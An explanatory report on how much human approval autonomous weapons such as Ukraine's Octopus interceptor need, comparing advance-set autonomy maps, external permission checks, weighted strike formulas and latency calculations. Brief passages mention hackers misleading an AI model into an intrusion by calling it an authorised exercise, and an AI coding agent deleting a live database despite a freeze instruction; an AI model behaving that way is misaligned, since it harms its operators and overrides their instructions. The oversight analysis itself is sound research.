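The Octopus is a small Ukrainian drone that destroys Shahed-type attack drones in the air. Ukraine began mass production in autumn 2025 and licensed the design to Britain that November. Fenbert (2026), in *Kyiv to buy 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones for Ukrainian military*, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry announced an order for 8,000 in April 2026. Censor.NET, in *UK representatives see latest version of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone*, puts the Octopus's success rate at 70 per cent or more.

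Sources conflict on how much human approval the Octopus interceptor drone needs. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine says it is designed to detect and destroy drones without a person approving each intercept, and compares it to the directive's operator-supervised weapons. Accounts of its equipment support a narrower claim, that it can track a target and steer to it automatically. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* reports that image recognition steers it to the target in the final phase of flight. Ukraine's General Staff says it has an automatic target-tracking module, according to Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*. UNN's *Ukraine scales production of Octopus-100 interceptor drones* mentions automatic terminal guidance that works despite jamming.

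If a person picks the target and the Octopus steers itself only through the final approach, it has a human in the loop and would count as semi-autonomous under the directive. Fenbert calls it "self-guided", which could be true whether or not a person approves the target. There is good evidence that the final approach is automatic, but much weaker evidence that nobody approves the target.

Other Ukrainian interceptors still depend on a person at the start. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes an unnamed model that automates 95 per cent of the interception and has been through combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Its operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage. The percentage does not reliably show who is in control, because the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that SkyFall, another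 Ukrainian maker, was testing interceptors that launch automatically once radar detects an attack.

### The race for speed

Armies also have a competitive reason to give up human approval. An essay on machine-speed warfare in The Cipher Brief explains it using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Software can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who removes the person could act orders of magnitude faster. The essay limits this argument to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome.

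The essay's numbers come from a cybersecurity industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who has a person review every repair may therefore finish too late. The numbers are good evidence that attackers on networks have become faster, but weaker evidence about drones, where a mistake can kill someone and the side that shoots first does not always win.

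The argument has nonetheless reached American policy. Some US leaders say the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, now says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though it also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

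The competitive argument is much stronger against requiring approval than against allowing a veto. Approval adds the operator's thinking time to every shot, while a veto adds none if the machine does not pause for it. An opponent who removes all the supervisors therefore gains no speed, although he saves on staff and radio links. But without a pause, the supervisor has only as much time as the engagement lasts. That may be enough against a missile thirty seconds away. At close range, designers have to either add a delay, which gives an opponent without supervisors a speed advantage, or accept that the supervisor can stop only the next shot.

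Speed also makes it easier to start a fight by accident, for example if two countries' border drones return fire automatically. Vetoes may not stop such an exchange, because each supervisor sees a real threat approaching and has no reason to cancel the response. The danger is greater when a system strikes back at the launcher than when it only shoots down what is coming at it. A government that loses an uncrewed drone has time to think before it retaliates. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, which he could not have done if retaliation had been automatic.

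Speed also helps only if the decisions are good. If an air-defence system cannot tell decoys from armed drones, deciding faster will make it run out of ammunition sooner. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit. But he added that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The essay on machine-speed warfare concedes that the evidence to justify such trust does not yet exist for most of the autonomous systems that armies are fielding or considering.

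The same essay is just as critical of approval that has become a formality. A reviewer who cannot check the machine's reasoning adds delay without adding much safety. The essay recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until the review is real, or else admitting that the machine is deciding and designing controls for that. High volume alone does not prove that a review is empty. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the targets. With a hundred analysts, each would have a manageable 120 a week to check, but with three, each would have 4,000 and could do little more than approve the targets unchecked.

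### What a veto depends on

Carey argues that approving every lethal engagement requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. He thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and calls the approval requirement "effectively dead". But a veto needs the same three things, and the consequences of missing one are worse than with approval, because the machine goes ahead anyway.

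A supervisor's veto depends on a communications link, which is the condition an enemy can most easily attack. Near the front in Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts drones off from their operators, and Carey writes that the human contribution often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. A ship's crew has an even more secure link to its gun, because the operator and the gun are on the same vessel.

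The intervention window has to be long enough for the supervisor to notice a mistake, understand it and send a stop command, and for that command to reach the drone. Six seconds might be enough to cancel a shot at a contact the supervisor was already watching, but is unlikely to be enough for one that has just appeared among thirty others.

The supervisor also has to be paying attention for a veto to work. DroneXL reported that interceptor pilots handle one engagement at a time, and that automation would help an outnumbered army by letting one pilot oversee several. Giving each pilot more interceptors to oversee makes the defence cheaper, but leaves less attention for each one.

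Designers must also decide what the drone does when one of these conditions fails. If it breaks off its attack whenever it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, nobody can stop it, and the only human control left is what people decided before launch.

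## The case for setting goals and limits in advance

Supporters of setting goals and limits in advance want people to make the important decisions when they have enough time and information. An operator has neither when a drone is diving at a target and an enemy is jamming its radio. The day before, a commander may have had time to consult maps, intelligence reports and a lawyer. In 2026 several writers proposed moving the main decision to that earlier point, though they disagree about whether a person should still approve the most serious actions.

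Michael Carey's argument, which the Lieber Institute published in August 2026, starts from commanders' legal responsibility for the operations they command, whatever weapons they use. Carey thinks this responsibility means little unless it attaches to a judgement the commander actually made. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He would attach responsibility to the slower choices of what instructions the machine carries and where and when it may act on them.

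### Carey's ratings, programs and maps

The scheme begins with certification, in which each system gets a rating for each "program" it can run. Carey uses "program" to mean all the instructions a machine has before it meets a target, including the classes of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. A drone might earn a high rating for attacking tanks in open country and a low one for telling a mortar crew from farm workers. Carey does not say who would certify the systems.

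The commander chooses a program, much as a ship's commander chooses a doctrine for the Aegis system. That may be enough on a ship, but attack drones over land are harder to manage this way because the right program can change "block by block and hour by hour". Changing it in flight requires a radio link, which jamming may have cut.

Carey proposes loading the changes before launch as a map. The commander divides the area into cells, classifies the risk in each one, and gives each a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. A drone's permitted actions in a cell depend on that maximum and on the drone's own rating. If a cell contains no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating may attack a defined class of target by itself during the set time. If a cell contains a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating may do so, and any other needs direct human control.

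The drone carries the map and a clock, so it switches programs by itself when it crosses a line on the map or reaches a set time. As a fail-safe, Carey also wants the drone to drop to its most restrictive mode when a time window expires or it crosses a boundary, and to stay in that mode until someone loads a new designation. He presumably means a boundary beyond which the drone has no valid instructions, since otherwise a map of many cells would be useless.

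Armies already control firepower by place and time. They open "kill boxes", areas where their forces may fire for a set period, and mark no-fire areas around places they want to protect. Carey presents his scheme as the same practice with a level of autonomy added. One difference is that a pilot who attacks in a kill box can still look at the target first.

### A flight over a village, a platoon and empty ground

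Carey imagines a drone that crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight. He gives no settings, so those in this table are only illustrative.

| Cell | Ceiling from 14:00 to 14:40 | If the drone finds a tank | If the link is also down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | A person approves each attack | It sends a picture and waits | It does not attack |
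| Friendly platoon | No attacks | It does not attack | It does not attack |
| Empty enemy ground | Autonomous attack on armoured vehicles | It attacks | It attacks |

Suppose the link fails soon after launch. The drone passes a tank in the village without attacking, because nobody can approve a strike. Over the platoon, its software mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, but the ceiling prevents it from firing. At 14:20 it finds a tank on the empty ground and destroys it. At 14:41 it finds another there and holds fire, although nothing on the ground has changed. With a single program for the whole flight, the commander would have had to either spare every tank or endanger the village and the platoon.

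The scheme also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. Jamming can block satellite navigation, and the drone must then work out where it is from its own movements, with an error that grows over time. If the error grows by ten metres a minute, after fifteen minutes the drone may be 150 metres from its estimated position. A house 100 metres inside the village boundary would then be at risk from a drone applying the rules for empty ground. Carey replies that engineers can measure this drift, and that nobody should certify a system to act alone in a cell if its position error is too large for that cell. Commanders would therefore need to set wide margins around villages or withdraw permission after a set number of minutes without satellite navigation.

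### Oktenli's permission check

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, would add a check at the moment of action. He argues that if a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, even though the commander is accountable for the result.

He also doubts that an AI model's built-in restraint can withstand a clever enemy. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that state-linked hackers had used a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations, by telling it the job was an authorised defensive exercise. An enemy who can feed a drone false information might similarly get it to treat a forbidden strike as permitted.

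Oktenli would therefore put the permission check outside the model, ideally in hardware that the model cannot alter. The model proposes an action, and the separate mechanism allows or refuses it. Before a high-stakes action, the machine must pause for a limited time and abort if it has not received the necessary authority by the end. This means the machine does not strike if the officer fails to respond, a case that Viteznik's five-second pause left unresolved.

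How much human approval an action needs depends on the stakes. A drone could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target to dive into, would need a person's approval before attacking near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also give a person more control over the decision when its inputs became less trustworthy or a proposed action did not match its own assessment.

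Unlike Carey, Oktenli puts the human back in the loop for the gravest actions. If a munition with the highest rating finds a rocket launcher near a hospital after jamming has cut the link, Carey's rules allow it to attack, but Oktenli's require it to abort. Carey objects to relying on human approval because jamming can block it, but in Oktenli's design jamming only prevents the strike and leaves the patients no worse protected. The drawback is military, because the launcher survives and the enemy learns to park launchers beside hospitals and jam the link.

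How much else they disagree about depends on what Oktenli means by a strike that "risks irreversible harm". Taken literally, the phrase would require approval even for attacking the tank on empty ground, since every killing is irreversible. His example of civilian infrastructure suggests a narrower meaning, under which both men might let the drone attack the tank without approval.

Oktenli also warns that a series of steps can cause harm even if each one looks harmless, and that a control which checks one action at a time will miss this. His remedy of tying authority to the importance of the target should catch a series that ends in a strike, but probably not one in which twenty drones each move a little closer to a border until the other side thinks it is under attack.

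The engineering is at an early stage. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the Pentagon agency DARPA, describes a related design that scores how trustworthy a machine's sensors are, from 0 to 1. As the score falls, the machine drops from full autonomy to half speed, then to quarter speed and a return home, and finally switches off its motors. In 350 simulated runs, the design had an unsafe-action rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold.

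Oktenli proposed 75 further runs on a small rover with $484 worth of parts. A command would count as unsafe if it exceeded the rover's current speed or turning limit, so even good results would be weak evidence about strikes. Switching off the motors is also a much better last resort for a rover than for a drone in flight.

### Omand's weights

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that commanders should decide in advance how a machine weighs one harm against another. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions when fighting on land. He writes in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from his June 2026 talk, that advances in AI have since changed his mind.

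A person deciding whether to strike has to ask how certain they are of the target, what destroying it would achieve, how many civilians might die, whether there is a less harmful way, and whether the decision can wait. Omand treats these as considerations to be weighted and traded off against each other. The commander would set the weights beforehand, and the machine would apply them to whatever it found.

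He gives no formula, but a simple one shows the idea:

score = (p × V) − (w × C)

Here p is the probability that the software has identified the target correctly, V is the target's military value, C is the expected number of civilian deaths, and w is the weight the commander gives to each death. The drone attacks if the score is above zero. Suppose a rocket launcher has a value of 10, the software is 90 per cent sure of its identification, and an attack would cause an expected 0.5 civilian deaths. If the commander sets the weight at 10, the score is 9 − 5 = 4 and the drone attacks. If the commander sets it at 20, the score is 9 − 10 = −1 and the drone holds fire.

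Omand thinks moral reasoning is easier to examine when it is set out as explicit weights than when a human decides in three seconds under fire. If the machine gets it wrong, he holds "the commander who set the weights" responsible. Setting the weights forces a commander to state in advance how many civilian lives a launcher is worth, which some people will find honest and others repellent.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that responsibility is a relation between people, in which those subjected to force count as humans and not as "datapoints", and that an action can be lawful without being ethical. She is criticising efforts to build "responsible AI" in general, not Omand's weights, but a formula that represents civilians as C is an obvious example of what worries her.

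In practice, the weights cannot correct a wrong estimate. If the camera misses a family sheltering behind the launcher, C is zero and the drone attacks no matter how large w is. Omand expects machines with such weights to make fewer errors than people, but he cites no trial. He does recognise that a sea mine in a declared minefield needs much less ethical understanding than an autonomous weapon in a crowded city.

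### Actions a machine can undo

Another approach, from computer security, lets machines act alone when people can undo the result. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a class of reversible actions that software may take at machine speed. A program defending a network could block a suspicious address, for example, as long as the block expires automatically. The software must wait for approval before taking any action outside the envelope, and may not take the action at all if there is no time to wait.

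Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to allow. He considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are the severity of the harm, whether a competent person has time to review the action, whether something independent of the model can check it, and whether an enemy can manipulate the model's inputs. He cites a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze the code. A saved snapshot made it possible to reverse the deletion, which limited the damage.

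On a drone, the envelope could include circling, taking photographs and flying home, but not firing a missile. Dropping a medical kit falls in between, because the drop can't be undone but a wasted kit is a small loss. Ghanem designed the framework for software and acknowledges that physical systems, whose actions often can't be reversed, would need separate treatment. For armed drones, the idea is a good reason to stop asking for approval of minor actions, but it does little to justify letting a machine kill on its own.

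Visser (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*. In one of his hypothetical missions, an F-35 commander lets uncrewed Ghost Bat aircraft choose their own small manoeuvres within limits but keeps authority over lethal effects. Visser wants a person to remain the final decision-maker even when autonomous systems handle most of the flying and sensing.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a broader model, Synthesized Command and Control, which would adjust a machine's autonomy to the mission and its risk. High-risk missions would have more human involvement, and time-sensitive ones more autonomy. The model would also require human approval at set escalation thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and logs of decisions. It does not settle what to do when a situation is both high-risk and time-sensitive, such as a missile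 approaching a ship near an airliner's route, though people argue about these cases most.

Annett and Giordano are also more wary than Carey of making decisions in advance. They agree that as autonomy increases, people exercise their judgement more through design and policy, but they consider this a loss because nobody deliberates at the moment of action. They add that when a machine selects the options, it narrows the choice before anyone sees it.

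### When the information is old

A decision made early depends on information that can go out of date before the machine acts. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and that satellite images showed the changes. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military.

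People, not an autonomous weapon, chose this target, so the case counts against human approval as much as against control in advance. It also casts doubt on the idea that slower decisions are better informed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the base was a "deliberate" target, one planners select in advance, and that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The site's entry in the main targeting database had been out of date for years. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the information never reached the people who decided on the strike.

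Carey's time limits are meant for this problem, but the Pentagon's targeting software already had a weaker version of them. The software alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A limit that the drone enforces is harder to ignore than an alert, because permission to attack lapses unless someone renews it. But an officer in a hurry can still renew a cell without checking it.

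The officers preparing the Iran campaign were in a great hurry. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Maven software helped staff do in minutes much of the preparation that once took hours, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the Minab site. Commanders drawing up autonomy maps for the opening day of a war would face the same time pressure.

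A similar error occurred in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

Software may be better than overworked staff at finding outdated entries. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag doubtful targets for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already found some anomalies, according to a source in the report that Zee News cites. Such checks might well have flagged the school, which was visible in public images. But staff may stop checking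 targets themselves if they rely on software to do it. Some staff at US Central Command had already relied on Maven to spot outdated intelligence before the strike, although Palantir says that is not its responsibility.

### What a cell cannot show

Even a current map describes an area, not the particular people in it. Carey argues that maps suit the law of war because distinguishing civilians from fighters, and weighing civilian harm against military advantage, are "substantially" judgements about the environment. That is partly true, but on ground otherwise empty of civilians, a tank crew may be climbing out to surrender, or an ambulance may have taken a wrong turn. The ceiling for the map cell is the same in every case, so the drone's software has to detect the difference.

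A certified rating should therefore specify the conditions in which the drone earned it. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, it fell below 30 per cent. The software has improved since, but the shortfall suggests that a rating earned on a clear day should not apply in fog. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the same outlet that camouflage also limits automatic targeting, which captures less than half of targets as a result.

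Carey would reply that the realistic alternative is often no better, because an operator whose link has failed cannot see the raised hands either, and one with too many drones to watch may approve the strike without looking. This reply is strong when the force must strike at once and has no other weapon, but weaker when the drone can wait for the link to return or the attacker could use a weapon controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

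Carey's and Oktenli's schemes could also work together. The map would set the upper limit on what a drone may do, and the drone's sensors could lower that limit but never raise it. If the map permitted attacks on a cell and the camera picked up a crowd, the drone would hold fire or ask a person. This could protect people when the map is out of date, but only if the software recognises that something is wrong.

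Smaller cells and shorter windows would also make the map more accurate, but they would require more human attention. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep, on each side of the front, in which drones make movement close to suicidal. A stretch of that zone ten kilometres wide, on one side of the front, covers 250 square kilometres. If cells are five kilometres across and must be reclassified every hour, an officer has ten to classify and can spend six minutes on each. But a cell that size could contain a village, a platoon and empty ground. If cells are 500 metres across, there are 1,000 of them, and the officer has 3.6 seconds for each.

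Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and he would welcome maps drafted by AI as long as people make the final decision. If they had only 3.6 seconds for each cell, that decision would be as hasty as the target approvals he criticises. Commanders could avoid this by leaving most cells restricted and opening only the few where they expect to find targets. They would give up attacks elsewhere, but would have time to examine carefully the places where a machine may kill on its own.

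## How much time human review costs

Decision latency is the total time for data to reach a person, for the person to understand it and decide, and for the command to take effect. Its parts are sensing, transmission, understanding, choice and execution. A person can review an action only if they all fit inside the intervention window. If both clocks start when a drone's sensors could first show the problem, the test is:

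sensing + transmission + understanding + choice + execution < intervention window

Passing this test does not make a review a good one, since a person can answer in time and still be wrong.

### Where the seconds go

The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (FAA, 2022), reproduces US Navy figures for how long the pilot of a crewed aircraft takes to react to another aircraft on a collision course. The pilot takes 0.1 seconds to see the object, 1 second to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 seconds to realise that the two will collide, 4 seconds to decide which way to turn and 0.4 seconds to move the controls. The aircraft then takes 2 seconds to respond. Realising that a collision is coming and deciding which way to turn take 9 of the 12.5 seconds.

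A drone's operator also has to wait for data to travel over the link. For small drones nearby, the wait is short. The camera and goggles in *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) had a video delay of 48 milliseconds. In *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025), a drone filmed a person's hand signals and sent the video over WiFi to a nearby computer, which sent back commands. The video took 80 to 120 milliseconds, a command took about 12 milliseconds round trip, and the whole sequence up to the drone's movement took about 150 milliseconds. The link can be slower for larger drones that share the sky with airliners. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports that the industry standard allows up to 1 second for data to come down, half a second to display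 it and 1 second for the command to go up.

Software first needs time to find an object. Ukraine's Avengers software takes about 2.2 seconds to detect one in drone video, according to defence ministry figures that US Army helicopter pilot James Andreasen cites in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*.

Practised people can react very fast. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced pilots in a racing simulator and found an average of 220 milliseconds between an eye movement and the matching steering command. But these pilots flew the same track repeatedly, first looked at each gate an average of 1.5 seconds before reaching it, and never had to decide whether an object was a gate.

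People who have to make a judgement take much longer. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues timed twelve military drone pilots' responses to 261 traffic alerts during simulated Reaper flights through busy Californian airspace. From alert to final command, the pilots averaged about 42 seconds with a basic display and 34 with one that suggested manoeuvres and let them test alternatives. Most of the difference came from choosing and entering a new course, which took 13 seconds instead of 22.

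| Stage | Reported time | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.1 to 2.2 seconds | FAA (a pilot's eye); Modern War Institute (detection software) |
| Transmission, both ways | 0.1 to 2.5 seconds | *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (WiFi); Stroeve and colleagues (the standard's limits, including display) |
| Understanding | 6 to 22 seconds | FAA (recognising a collision course); Fern and colleagues (from alert to starting a command) |
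| Choice | 4 to 22 seconds | FAA (left or right); Fern and colleagues (choosing a course and entering it) |
| Execution | Under 0.1 to 2.4 seconds | *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (a small drone starts to move); FAA (a pilot's hand and a crewed aircraft) |

The figures come from different tasks and some of the stages overlap, so adding up the right-hand ends would overstate the total. They still show that people account for most of the delay. A better display saved Fern's pilots about eight seconds, while a better radio might save two.

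How long people take also depends on how much the system leaves them to decide. In simulations that Stroeve and colleagues cite, remote pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond, including time spent talking to air traffic control, when the system showed only which directions to avoid. When it gave exact instructions, the pilots were closer to obeying than reviewing, and they responded in 2.8 seconds on average, with individual responses ranging from under 1 second to over 10.

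Pilots in a hurry also skip steps. In tests by NASA (2020) with short-range sensors, pilots sent their first manoeuvre about 10 seconds after a caution and 7 seconds after a more urgent warning, but they often could not wait for a controller's approval. In Fern's study, pilots told the controller before manoeuvring only 65 per cent of the time.

Stroeve and colleagues simulated the effect of that consultation in 72 encounters between two drones whose pilots followed the avoidance guidance. The total delay was 4.5 seconds, or 14.5 seconds if the pilots consulted a controller. The drones came closer than the safety standard allows in 2.8 per cent of encounters with the shorter delay and 9.7 per cent with the longer one. In one encounter, however, the drones got past each other only with the longer delay. With the shorter delay, the pilots kept responding to each other's turns, and the drones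 wove about without getting past.

### Two worked examples

Suppose two drones fly head-on at 30 metres per second each and detect each other at 100 metres. They close at 60 metres per second, so they collide in 1.7 seconds. By then, the FAA's pilot would have recognised an aircraft but not yet realised that it was going to hit. Even the 2.8-second average for obeying a direct instruction is too long. A racing pilot on a fast link might swerve in time, but only by reflex, with no time to consider whether to do so. At this range, drones have to avoid each other automatically.

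Suppose a radar detects an attack drone 2 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second. The drone arrives in 40 seconds, which is long enough to go through the FAA's 12.5-second sequence three times. If ten drones arrive together and one person handles them in turn, they have 4 seconds for each. On average, that is enough time to obey an instruction, but not to make the kind of judgement that took the FAA's pilot 10 seconds before he touched the controls.

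The window is a little shorter than that, because the defenders have to fire before the drone arrives. If they must fire while it is still 500 metres away, the operator has 30 seconds, or 3 seconds per drone if there are ten.

Turning the sum round gives the distance at which a sensor must detect the attackers for review to be possible:

distance = speed × decision latency × number of targets per reviewer

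An attacker flying at 50 metres per second covers 625 metres during a review latency of 12.5 seconds, and reviewing ten such attackers one after another requires 6.25 kilometres. Whether people have time to review an attack therefore depends partly on what an army has spent on radars and staff. Designers of civil systems already set warning times to give people time to respond. In a project that NASA (2023) described, a collision-avoidance system for rotorcraft gives a caution about 90 seconds before the closest approach and a command about 30 seconds before it. Fern's pilots had 70 seconds to respond and took 34 on average, which left 36 seconds for a late detection or a slow turn.

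Sometimes people can't intervene only because the system wasn't designed to let them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In 60 of them, people had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. Sometimes the agent finished faster than anyone could react, and sometimes it took a consequential step without pausing for approval. A pause would have fixed the second problem, and the delay would have mattered little if the task was not urgent. In another 42 cases, someone noticed the problem but the attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed. For a drone, too, latency includes the time until the stop command takes effect, which may be well after the operator presses the button.

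### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The experiments tested planning rather than drone flight. Staff and software proposed ways of using aircraft and weapons in simulated battles, and the Air Force compared the speed and quality of their proposals.

DASH-2, held in July, tested software for one step of the process, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write the software. They often sat beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, and tested their code in 45-minute simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

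Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about 8 seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Breaking Defense calculated that the AI was roughly 400 times faster per plan. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for which sensor suits the weather. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message.

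The Air Force's account is more favourable to the software. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to over 90 per cent. The two accounts are compatible if the staff's plans also had many faults. The speed figures are harder to reconcile, because Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, not 400. He may have been measuring something different, such as the time people spent working with the tools.

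In September, American, Canadian and British crews in DASH-3 had the harder task of producing whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The AI tools took under a minute, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were valid.

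That result counts against the assumption that slower human work is better, but the contest was uneven. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and kept the crews under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The people forgot or misremembered some of the material, whereas the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative so that its software could process them.

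The organisers saw no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). But the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether the software still made the weather errors seen in DASH-2. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

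### What checking does to a 400-fold advantage

Claude concluded from DASH-2 that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Even a short check would take most of the time spent on each plan. Staff needed 320 seconds per plan and the AI needed 0.8 seconds, so the AI was 400 times as fast. If a person spent a minute checking each AI plan, the total would rise to 60.8 seconds, which is only about 5 times as fast as staff.

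Faster software would barely help, because even if the AI took no time, the advantage would still be only 5.3. Halving the check to 30 seconds would raise it to about 10, while a five-minute check would almost eliminate it. The one-minute check is an assumption and may be optimistic, because a subtle error is harder to spot than an absurd one. The calculation also slightly understates the AI's advantage, since it includes no check of staff plans. With a one-minute check on both, the advantage would be about 6.

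Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. Because the tools ranked their solutions, a person could instead check the top three for each problem in about an hour, but the software would have ruled out the other 99 per cent without human review.

A later Air Force experiment, called MASH, combined tools for three successive steps in May 2026 and so measured something closer to the whole job. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they finished five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and the data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air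 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. The match with the calculation above is partly luck, but a gain of about fivefold is a more believable guide to what a crew can expect than a gain of 400-fold.

Even a fivefold gain matters when the plan is for the next hour, but it makes no difference to the two drones 100 metres apart, which no planning staff could help.

### Detections and reviewers in Ukraine

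Ukraine's Avengers system detected 12,000 targets a week in 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. That is an average of one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each check takes a minute, two people on duty at all times could keep up with that average. But detections come in clusters, so a team staffed for the average will fall behind when many important targets appear at once. If an armoured column sets off 40 detections in two minutes, the two reviewers will need 20 minutes to check them all, and some of the vehicles will have reached cover by then.

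The volume has grown since. According to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or one every 13 seconds. DELTA is the shared digital map on which Ukrainian units record what they find. Troops add more than 8 million objects to it a month, or about three a second. It also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. Janes reports that Ukraine's automated detection system processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. If "stream" means the same thing in both figures, the software examines less than a twentieth of the video, and the number of detections could still rise considerably.

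Janes also gives the system's detection rate as 70 per cent, which leaves people to find the rest by watching.

Andreasen, who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, writes that an operator watches up to thirty feeds chosen for the current fight. When the software flags a vehicle, a person looks at it, classifies it only as far as the picture allows, and publishes it to the map. Nearby crews, analysts and the local commander see it at once, and the commander already has authority to attack.

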